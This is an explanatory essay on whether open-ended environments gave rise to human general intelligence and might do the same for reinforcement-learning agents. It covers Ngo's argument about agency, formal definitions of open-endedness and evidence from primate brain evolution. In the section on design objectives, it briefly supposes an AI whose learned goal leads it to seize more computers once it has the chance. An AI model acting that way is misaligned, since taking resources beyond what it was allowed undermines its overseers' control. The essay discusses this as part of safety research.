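# Open-ended environments as a source of general intelligence in humans and AI agents

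## The argument and the terms it uses

An open-ended environment is a setting that keeps presenting new, learnable challenges instead of a fixed list of tasks. The usual example is the natural world, including human societies. General intelligence is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike those that evolution or training prepared a system for. Some AI researchers think humans became generally intelligent because they had to achieve their goals in a world that never stopped posing new problems, and that an artificial agent might develop general intelligence the same way if trained in a rich enough world. They usually propose training it with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a system so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely.

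Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a compact version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). There he tried to make the most compelling case that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, might threaten humanity's existence. He discusses open-ended environments in only a few sentences, in a chapter on goals and agency, and those sentences combine three claims that could be true or false independently of each other.

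### Three claims in one passage

1. Humans developed their general intelligence because they needed to interact with an open-ended environment to achieve their goals.
2. Training an RL agent in a complex simulated 3D world, or perhaps through extended conversations in language alone, is an analogous route to AGI.
3. In such settings, agents that strategise about the effects of their actions over long time horizons will generally do better, so training pushes AI systems towards agency.

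Ngo presents this as a reason to think developers will struggle to build an AI that does intellectual work without making it goal-directed.

Even if humans owe their general intelligence to an open-ended world, agents in simulations might not acquire it. Evolution worked on bodies with hunger, rivals and kin over an enormous span of time, and a simulated world may leave out whichever of these mattered most. If human intelligence came mainly from some other source, even a close resemblance between the savannah and the simulator would give no reason to expect general intelligence from either.

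The claim about long horizons concerns only which behavior scores well, and it could hold where the other two claims fail. Training on one long game can reward foresight and still produce an agent that can do nothing but play that game. Conversely, a world might supply an endless series of new puzzles that each take seconds, and an agent there could develop very broad abilities without ever benefiting from planning a day ahead.

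Ngo thinks competition among many agents would push harder towards agency, since rigid plans do badly against rivals, but he notes that such interactions are hard to predict and that in humans they also produced altruism. He is very uncertain which kind of training will produce AGI. If several kinds work, he expects economic pressure to favour the one that makes the most agentic systems, because those will be the most useful.

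A few paragraphs earlier in the same chapter, Ngo gives an argument that supports the opposite conclusion. He writes that agency is a set of capabilities that training has to develop, and that it "won't arise without selection for it". He imagines language models becoming competent enough to answer questions no human can answer, while still having no goals. He compares them to the human visual system, which does very useful cognition without being goal-directed in its own right. He also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills that seem hardest to people are often the easiest for machines. Scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than goal-directedness.

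Both arguments assume that agency comes from selection. They differ on whether training that does not select for agency can produce general intelligence. If reading and answering questions is enough, then open-ended environments are one route among several, and developers could avoid the pressure towards agency by choosing another. Developers cannot avoid that pressure if general intelligence requires acting in an open-ended world.

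### Six traits of agency

Ngo treats agency as a matter of degree and describes it using six traits. The last column of the table follows his examples, with some details filled in.

| Trait | What it involves | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model built from third-person data, whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
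| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that can only split a question into subproblems and work through them in order |
| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a rule against lying even where a lie would turn out better |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future | A controller that runs one factory and ignores what its choices do elsewhere or years later |
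| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the single plan it judges best | A person whose impulses and considered aims pull in different directions |
| Flexibility | Adapting the plan as circumstances change | The digger wasp *Sphex*, which in the classic account repeats its nest inspection each time somebody moves its prey |

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Ngo argues that agency requires a combination of abilities, so a system can fall short of it in many ways, but does not claim that the list is complete or precise.

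Researchers disagree about how closely the traits are linked. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview, Daniel Filan compared them to sliders that can be set separately, and contrasted this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI endangers humanity. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that the dangerous traits become very hard to leave out of extremely intelligent systems, but doubted that the same holds for systems near human level or noticeably above it. The disagreement bears directly on training in open-ended worlds, where rewarding good long plans might strengthen planning and flexibility without increasing the scale of an agent's goals. Every training environment is small compared with the real world, so large-scale goals would have to arise by generalisation.

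### What a system was selected for and what it wants

Ngo distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which are what evolution or its developers selected it to do well at, from the agent's own goals. An agent can do well at something without wanting it. Insects, for example, contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they don't need to understand those societies. He suspects the same is true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. A trading program could likewise accumulate wealth, and with it power, without having a concept of either.

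A creature can want less than its selection would favour, or more. Ngo gave Filan the example of dogs, which breeding in theory rewards for taking over the world, in a stylised and abstract sense, but whose motivations never moved that way. Humans want more than their selection favoured. Some people hope to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never significantly favoured ancestors who cared about such things.

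In a discussion below the 2020 chapter, Ngo gave an example in which an AI's training rewards are consistent with more than one goal. Developers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem, and during training it can only think. They may have given it the goal of solving maths problems by any available means, or of solving them by thinking. Both goals would have earned the same reward, and they would lead to different behaviour only once the AI had the chance to seize more computers. So even if long-horizon strategy wins in training, the AI that uses it may or may not care about the long run.

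### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition that depends on who is watching. A system produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts: designs, papers, game strategies. An observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and predicts a later one, number $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction. The sequence is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

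$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if having seen more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if that observer finds it both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not learnable, because seeing the earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one.

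*Causality in the human niche* (2025) distinguishes open-ended systems, which allow true novelty and surprise, from closed ones, which may still be complex. Chess seems closed because its rules never change, but a program that learns chess by playing against itself can be open-ended for a human expert. Hughes and colleagues make this point about Go, and the same holds for chess. The program keeps finding strategies that surprise strong players, who improve by studying them. An oracle who already knows perfect play would find no strategy new, and an average player eventually can't follow the program's play well enough to learn from it. Even at its best, such self-play produces a superhuman player of only one game, so a system can meet the definition of open-endedness without producing general intelligence.

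Whether Minecraft, a video game of gathering materials and building with blocks, is open-ended depends on what one counts as an artifact. Voyager, an agent built on a language model, sets its own curriculum in the game and keeps a library of working skills to reuse. If the artifacts are the tools Voyager unlocks, an observer will eventually stop being surprised, because the game has a finite set of recipes. If they are the things people build, the observer may be surprised for years, but much of that novelty comes from the people.

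Human culture is the best example of an open-ended system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student reading through a field. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper helps with the later ones. Learnability depends on people being able to compress what they know into a form their collective memory can hold. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will learn little from an article on the chain rule.

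All of these tests are finite, because no observer can watch a system forever. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition up to some time limit. They put that limit at about a month of training for one agent in a large family of simulated 3D tasks. They don't consider language models trained on a fixed dataset open-ended, because an observer who can model the dataset will eventually find nothing new. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places language models with added memory and agents that modify themselves between static models and fully open-ended ones.

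Hughes and colleagues' definition is of a system that makes things, while Ngo's claim is about an environment that an agent acts in. The definition applies to an environment if we treat the environment as the system and the agent as the observer. The environment must then keep surprising the agent in ways that the agent's experience helps it to master. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, argue that novelty and learnability are not enough, because an agent can endlessly take in new and learnable material without getting better at anything. They instead measure the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time.

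Their example is a machine with infinitely many switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of them and receives the sum of their hidden values, plus noise. The average switch is worth −1, so choosing switches at random loses reward on average, and reward can keep rising only while the agent keeps learning which switches have positive values. An agent's reward hits a ceiling if it confines itself to a fixed number of switches, but not if it gradually widens its range. But the proofs cover only bandits, which are problems where an action brings a reward without changing the world. Looking ahead in a bandit helps an agent only to gather information, because there is nothing to build, save or wreck. An environment can therefore be open-ended, at least by this definition, and still give very little of the reward for long-range strategy that Ngo's argument relies on.

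### Reward, return and the horizon

That reward depends on how designers set up the training. An RL agent has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that picks its next action from what it has observed. After each action it receives a number, the reward. One run of a task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Designers often count later rewards for less by multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. For an episode of $N$ steps, with $R_1$ the reward after the first action, the return from the start is

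$$G_0 = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} R_N$$

The horizon is how far ahead consequences still affect this sum. It shrinks if the episode is short or if $\gamma$ is small.

Suppose an agent gathers berries. Picking by hand earns a reward of 1 at every step. Weaving a basket takes two steps, which earn nothing, but the agent then earns 2 at every step.

| Set-up | Return by hand | Return with basket |
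|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| 5 steps, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1.94 | 0.88 |
| 3 steps, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.71 | 1.62 |

The bushes are the same in every row, but training favours the basket only in the first, where the horizon is long enough to make the investment worthwhile. The basket is a simple instrumental goal, worth having only because it helps achieve another goal.

An agent that always starts by weaving a basket, in effect out of habit, earns as high a return as one that works out what the basket is for. Ngo told Filan that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that long horizons, varied environments or scarce data require more than memorisation. If every episode brought different plants and materials, the weaving habit would often fail, and an agent that could work out which tool was worth making would score higher.

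## How human general intelligence may have arisen

Many animals rely on inborn abilities that each handle one type of problem, which psychologists call modules. Some birds that store food, for example, have an exceptional memory for places but aren't especially clever in other ways. Modules are fast and need little brain tissue, so it is puzzling that evolution produced anything more general.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes the obstacles to evolving a general ability. Such an ability needs a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it brings no benefit until the animal has learned something useful with it. To learn, the animal has to pick out the few details that matter, then choose among a huge number of possible responses, sometimes while a predator is approaching. General intelligence should therefore evolve mainly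 where the social or physical environment is unpredictable, because inborn solutions keep failing there.

An open-ended environment is unpredictable in this way, so Ngo's claim about human evolution has a plausible mechanism. But researchers disagree about what made life so unpredictable for human ancestors in particular. Most of their evidence concerns brain size, which they can estimate from fossil skulls. The australopiths, early members of the human line, had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and human brains are about three times as large (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, 2025).

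### Five accounts of the pressure

Finding food is the most obvious candidate for the pressure that produced general intelligence. Fruit ripens at different times in scattered places, and some of the richest foods are hidden in shells, bark or soil. An animal that lives on one such food can evolve a module for it, but an animal that eats dozens, each with its own season and method of extraction, gains more from being able to learn and reason about them all. If this was the main pressure, species with more demanding diets should have larger brains, and their young should take a long time to become competent foragers.

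The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts argues that versatile individuals outlast specialists over many changes in habitat, a process he calls variability selection. A population closely adapted to woodland loses its advantage when the woodland dries out. If it then adapts to grassland, it loses its advantage again when the rains return. If Potts is right, brains should have grown most where and when the climate was least stable.

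Daniel Sol has defended a related idea about animals in general, the cognitive buffer hypothesis. It holds that a large brain helps an animal survive novel conditions by letting it invent new behaviour, so large-brained species should do better in unfamiliar places. Burkart and colleagues review bird studies that fit this prediction. Birds that innovate more tend to have larger brains and to colonise new areas more successfully.

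According to Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, the pressure to evolve greater intelligence came from other members of the group. Primates have to keep track of who is allied with whom, and a fixed trick for outwitting a rival stops working once the rival learns it. To cooperate, they also have to judge who can be relied on. Species that live in larger groups should therefore have larger brains, and in particular a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. It is less clear that social life would favour a general ability, since it might have produced animals that were excellent at reading faces and intentions but no better than other apes at handling objects.

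John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", an idea Steven Pinker later developed. Plants and animals defend themselves with toxins, shells, speed and camouflage, which improve only over many generations. People can overcome these defences within one lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, for example to invent a trap or a way to cook out a toxin. A general ability is useful because every species has different defences. This account predicts that tool-making, language and cooperation between unrelated people evolved together, since a plan is more useful to somebody who can explain it and get help with it. The prediction is hard to test because humans are the only living species with all three traits.

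Michael Tomasello and Joseph Henrich emphasise culture. People survive on knowledge they could never have worked out alone, so a child gains most by learning what others know. Genes can't supply this knowledge in advance, because it differs from place to place and changes over generations. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models a version of the idea in which selection favours brains that can store and manage information, whether learned from others or alone. Tomasello's version predicts that human children will stand out in learning from others and communicating with them before they stand out in anything else.

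Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace human culture back to foraging. Hunter-gatherers live in small camps, move between them often and cooperate with unrelated people, which gives each person access to the ideas of many others.

### Diet, group size and climate

In data Dunbar published in the 1990s, primate species that lived in larger groups had a relatively larger neocortex, while the share of fruit in their diet seemed to make no difference. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recalls learning this idea, the social brain hypothesis, as an undergraduate and finding it convincing.

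She later tested it with two colleagues and got the opposite result. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. They classified each species by diet (leaves, fruit, both, or a diet that included animal protein) and by group size, social system and mating system. They corrected for body size and for how closely the species were related, since close relatives may have similar brains just because they share an ancestor. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and the social measures did not predict brain size.

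Later analyses have again found some role for social life. In *Why big brains?* (2021), every best-fitting model of primate brains included diet, but whole-brain size was also linked to two measures of sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022). Some of the disagreement seems to come from which measure of brain size researchers use. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality was associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body.

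The relative importance of social and foraging challenges may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) examined the whole brain and two regions involved in planning and self-control. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard its food is to find, predicted the size of all three. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, mattered about as much as distance for one region, the frontal pole. It mattered much less for the whole brain and had no statistically significant effect on the other region.

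All these studies share a weakness that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe. A species may live in large groups because its large brain, which evolved for some other reason, lets it manage them. Similarly, a diet of fruit supplies more energy than one of leaves, so it may sustain a large brain without being the reason the brain evolved. Whatever enlarged other primates' brains may also not be what enlarged ours. In an article for the research-summary site TheScienceBreaker, DeCasien's team suggested that selection for the technical skills of hunting and cooking may have come first in humans, with complex social skills building on them.

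Fossils allow a test of Potts's account within the human line. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) combined a large set of fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past climates. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, but climate explained little of the variation in brain size. This result does not support Potts's account, although the study leaves out the earlier period when brains first grew larger.

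*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew mainly within species, not in jumps between one species and the next, and that they grew faster in more recent lineages. One would expect this gradual, accelerating growth if the selection pressure for intelligence increased along with intelligence, as it would if the pressure came from culture or from competition between clever people. Many small climatic swings might also produce gradual growth, but there is less reason to expect them to accelerate it.

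### A model of brain growth

In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to get beyond correlations by building a mathematical model of how brains develop and evolve. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain how it works. Each individual in the model is a female who divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills. Those skills bring in more energy by helping her with four kinds of challenge:

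- Ecological: she faces the environment alone, for instance when foraging.
- Cooperative: she and a partner face the environment together.
- Competition between individuals: she faces another individual.
- Competition between groups: she and a partner face another pair.

The researchers searched for the mix of challenges that would make brains and bodies evolve to the sizes seen in people. The best fit was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals, the best fit was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

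In the model, cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills, and competition did not make them grow either. Human-sized brains evolved only when a large share of the challenges were ecological and foragers who already had many skills still gained a good deal from learning another. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think culture could have kept learning this useful, because a group's accumulated knowledge gives even its most skilled members more to learn. But the model does not represent culture explicitly.

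González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used a new version of the model to track brain size as it evolved. In the model, selection favoured having more mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, and never favoured large brains directly. When the ecology is challenging and further learning remains beneficial, mutations that increase the number of follicles also tend to increase brain size, so larger brains evolve as a by-product.

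This result follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, people of the same age are equally likely to survive, however skilled they are, and only follicles directly affect fertility, so selection cannot act directly on brains, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. The result might differ in a model where cleverer people were better at escaping predators. Even in the existing model, large brains are useful because they hold the skills needed to get food.

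Other limitations matter more for Ngo's claim. The 60% figure is an estimate chosen to reproduce known brain sizes, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of little data on how early humans spent their time. The model also treats skill as a single quantity, so it cannot distinguish a population that excels at one task, such as cracking nuts, from one that thinks well about many kinds of problems. It may therefore explain large brains without explaining general intelligence. Ecological challenges take up a constant share of each individual's time in the model, and nobody invents new kinds of problems. The model comes closest to open-endedness in assuming that there is always more worth learning.

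### Children compared with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The children should have been ahead by about the same amount on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if Tomasello, a member of the team, was right about culture.

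| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Judging and adding quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what somebody was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for taking part in a culture, which then help children acquire all their other skills.

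Contrary to this pattern, the children also beat both ape species on three tasks about causes, such as working out from a noise which cup held a reward. The team accepts that the distinctive human ability might therefore be to understand hidden causes in general, including the thoughts and wishes that cause other people's behaviour. That would be closer to a general ability, and would fit the cognitive niche explanation as well as the cultural one. Humans ran all the tests, which may also have affected the results, although the team found no evidence in earlier studies that apes did better on the same social tasks with members of their own species.

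The experiment also compared chimpanzees that were ten years old on average with toddlers whose brains were still growing. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but the experiment can't show how much of that advantage comes from culture and how much from a brain that takes longer to mature.

### One ability or many modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argue that the human mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules. Human ancestors faced some problems in every generation, such as recognising faces and noticing cheats. A mechanism specialised for one of these problems solves it quickly and reliably, whereas a purely general reasoner would have to search through too many possibilities. Other researchers argue that the mind consists entirely of modules.

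The dispute matters for Ngo's claim because natural selection can produce a module only for a recurring problem. If the mind consisted only of modules, the constant novelty of an open-ended world could not have shaped it, and people's wide range of abilities would have to come from using old mechanisms for new purposes.

Burkart and colleagues argue against this view, citing evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically explains about 40% of the variation in their scores. Studies of mice have found a similar factor that explains 30% to 40% of the variation. Mice that score highly on it also tend to have better attention and working memory. The evidence from apes is more mixed. One team found a *g* factor in a study of 99 chimpanzees, but Herrmann and colleagues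 found none when they reanalysed their own results for chimpanzees and children.

Comparisons between species tend to be clearer. One review compared 62 primate species on innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deceiving others. A single factor explained 65% of the variation, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. If each species had evolved its own separate set of modules, there would be little reason for the same species to do well on all five.

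Critics doubt that such factors describe anything that evolved. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a related objection in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Good runners are often good swimmers too, but this doesn't mean there is an organ for athletics. Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a theory in which mental abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another develop.

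Even if *g* is real, it measures how individuals differ, while Ngo's claim is about an ability that nearly all humans share. A population of identical geniuses would have no *g* factor, because its members would not differ in ability.

A mixture of modules and general learning seems the most likely answer, and Burkart and colleagues prefer it. They point out that fast, automatic skills can be learned, and they call these learned skills secondary modules. An experienced chess player sees good moves at a glance, and chimpanzees from tool-using communities see a stick as a potential tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from elsewhere do not. Inborn tendencies also make general learning manageable by narrowing what a young animal pays attention to. Human infants prefer to look at faces, for example, and the young of many species investigate whatever their mother is handling.

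### How culture keeps creating problems

Other animals have cultures too. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time, and chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands, perhaps millions, of years. Researchers used to think that only human culture was cumulative. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage* (2025) describes cumulative culture as innovations building on earlier ones, and some definitions also require results that no individual could invent alone.

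Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that open-endedness sets human culture apart, rather than accumulation or accurate copying. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with two biological processes that also pass on information without changing DNA sequences: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes are switched on and off, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young. All of these can accumulate changes, but outside humans they run into constraints and stop. Human culture, Thomas Morgan told SciTechDaily, "never has to stop, it just keeps going."

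Part of the reason is that solutions create new problems. A village that learns to grow grain has to store it, and the store attracts rats and thieves. Written records then make it easier to track who owns what, but people have to learn to read them, and some may learn to forge them. Each of these problems is new but learnable, as Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires.

Winters (2019), in *Escaping optimization traps*, modelled how a culture might keep going in this way. A group that keeps refining its solution to one problem eventually gets stuck, because there is little left to improve. It escapes if it explores new problems fast enough that what it is trying to solve keeps changing, and its solutions then become more diverse and complex. In the model, individual innovation starts this process, and learning from other members of the group sustains it over long periods.

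People also get new goals from their culture. Burkart and colleagues point out that people pick up goals by copying whoever is successful or prestigious, so one generation may compete over cattle and another over exam results.

However, cumulative culture probably arose too late to have started the growth of human brains. Evidence from stone tools suggests that it arose in the Middle Pleistocene, which began less than 800,000 years ago, when brains had already grown well beyond australopith size. Wood, hide and spoken knowledge leave few traces, so the true date may be earlier. Even so, some intelligence had to come first, because a culture can only build on what its members can learn.

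### Genes, learning and culture

Genes evidently contribute something that upbringing can't replace. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with humans but still scored far below toddlers on the social tasks. Genes also affect how long a brain takes to grow and what an animal learns easily. Monkeys and people, for instance, learn to fear snakes much more readily than to fear flowers.

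About half the variation in *g* among the 99 chimpanzees was heritable. This estimate describes differences between the animals and can't be used to divide one chimpanzee's intelligence into a share from genes and a share from experience.

People turn this potential into skills by learning during their lifetimes, and much of what they learn comes from their culture. Herrmann and colleagues mention a study in which young children had spatial orientation preferences similar to those of great apes, while older children had the preferences of their own culture. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Testing this would be unethical, but the history of literacy supports the general idea. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Literacy then became normal within a few centuries, which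 is too fast for genetic change to explain.

The three contributions depend on each other, so their effects can't simply be added together. A genome that builds an excellent learner is of little use to someone with nothing to learn. Most of the tasks that make human intelligence look so general, such as algebra, surgery and chess, were not invented by any one person, and evolution never selected people to do them.

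### How well the evidence supports Ngo's claim

The evidence that open-ended environments gave rise to human general intelligence is weak if "environment" means the natural world. The ancestors of chimpanzees and humans separated about six million years ago, and chimpanzees have since had to cope with seasons, hidden food and scheming rivals without becoming nearly as generally intelligent as humans. Something else must explain the difference. Plausible candidates are hands freed by walking upright, a richer diet and an unusual readiness to learn from others, and several of these may have been necessary.

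The claim that open-ended environments gave rise to human general intelligence is better supported if the environment includes other people and the things they make. This would explain why brain growth sped up in later species, why young children are especially good at learning from others, and why the range of human abilities has kept growing without much further genetic change. But human intelligence partly created that environment, so cause and effect must have run in both directions.

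None of these tests distinguishes an environment that keeps producing new problems from one that is merely difficult or varied. A fixed but very large set of foods, predators and rivals might have been enough to favour a general learner. Humans are also a single case, and we were bound to observe it however unlikely it was. On the present evidence, open-ended culture explains well why general intelligence remained useful once people were already learning a great deal from one another, but researchers still disagree about what brought their ancestors to that point.

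## What the human case implies for machines

Humans prove that an environment can produce general intelligence. Anyone who plans to train machines in rich environments also needs to know how often environments do this. If most complex environments do, almost any ambitious simulation should work, but if hardly any do, developers could spend years building simulations that produce only specialized agents.

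### Easy paths and hard paths

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Ngo describes training a neural network as a search across a landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible setting of the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections and on which its behaviour depends. The height of a point is the loss, a measure of how badly a network with those weights does its training tasks. Training starts at a random point and takes many small steps downhill. Each step depends only on the slope nearby, so training can get stuck in a hollow (a local minimum) even if there is a far deeper valley elsewhere.

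The environment determines how much better networks with general intelligence score than narrow ones, and whether small steps towards general intelligence improve the score. If a few memorised tricks earn almost full marks, a general reasoner has almost no advantage. If only a reasoner can earn full marks but a half-formed reasoner does worse than the tricks, small steps towards reasoning lower the score. Animals face a similar obstacle because they must grow and feed a large brain before they benefit from it.

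According to the easy paths hypothesis, there are many environments where general solutions score far better and can be reached through small improvements. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complex collections of tasks. Developers would then have to find the particular features that stop training from getting stuck at solutions that small changes can't improve. These features might be competition between agents, realistic physics or certain kinds of human feedback. Which hypothesis is right depends partly on the search method, because a perfect optimiser would find the best solution even if small improvements didn't lead to it. Ngo assumes methods like today's, and networks with few built-in assumptions about what they will learn.

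Ngo takes the hard paths hypothesis seriously mainly because of the history of AI. Researchers have repeatedly expected a task, such as chess, Go or StarCraft, to require general intelligence, then built a program that mastered it and could do nothing else. Large networks are so good at fitting whatever feedback they get that they can memorise random answers. Training scores a network only on particular tasks, so it can't directly reward success on unseen ones. Regularisation constrains a network so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely. This helps with new examples of a familiar task, but it is unclear whether it could produce anything like the human ability to do mathematics, which evolution never selected for.

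The history of game-playing programs is better evidence about narrow environments than about open-ended ones. A chess or Go player only has to win at that one game, so it isn't surprising that these games produce specialists.

### Observers always find that their world sufficed

Our ancestors' environment produced general intelligence though nobody designed it to, which is a natural objection to the hard paths hypothesis. Ngo replies that we would observe this however unlikely it was. Only generally intelligent beings can ask how they came to be intelligent, and all of them will find that their own environment was good enough. Similarly, everyone in a survey of lottery winners would have bought a winning ticket, whatever the odds.

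Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, work out what this observer selection effect implies for an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. The argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in $10^{1000}$ does. Every civilisation in either universe will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

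Whether our existence is evidence for the first universe depends on a disputed question about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this and discover that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so

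$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{low number})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{1}{100}}=\frac{100}{101}$$

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number exactly cancels this advantage, so you should think heads and tails are equally likely.

If the relevant observers are evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption implies that our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The self-indication assumption implies that easy evolution is $10^{1000}$ times as likely as hard evolution, if the two seemed equally likely beforehand. That factor would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

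Even the self-indication assumption (SIA) would not show that easy paths to intelligence are common in machine training. It supports the view that planets like ours often produce intelligence, but those planets might all share something that a simulated world lacks.

### Intelligence in distant lineages

Under SSA, an observation is useful evidence only if observers could have existed without making it. The existence of echolocation is an example, because human intelligence didn't depend on it. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of comparable planets or on all of them. Finding it on Earth should then make you think the second possibility is 100 times as likely as the first.

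Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to intelligent animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The human and crow lines separated about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so the animals' abilities probably weren't extremely hard to evolve.

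More recent research strengthens this evidence. Fernando García-Moreno and collaborators found that birds, reptiles and mammals developed complex brain circuits independently, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025). The similarities between a crow's abilities and an ape's are therefore less likely to come from shared ancestry. *Time in mind* (2026) describes cuttlefish that can remember where they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the structure that supports such memories in mammals. Most cephalopods, the group that includes cuttlefish, live largely solitary lives, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. So a rich social life doesn't seem necessary for flexible learning, though it may be necessary for human-level intelligence.

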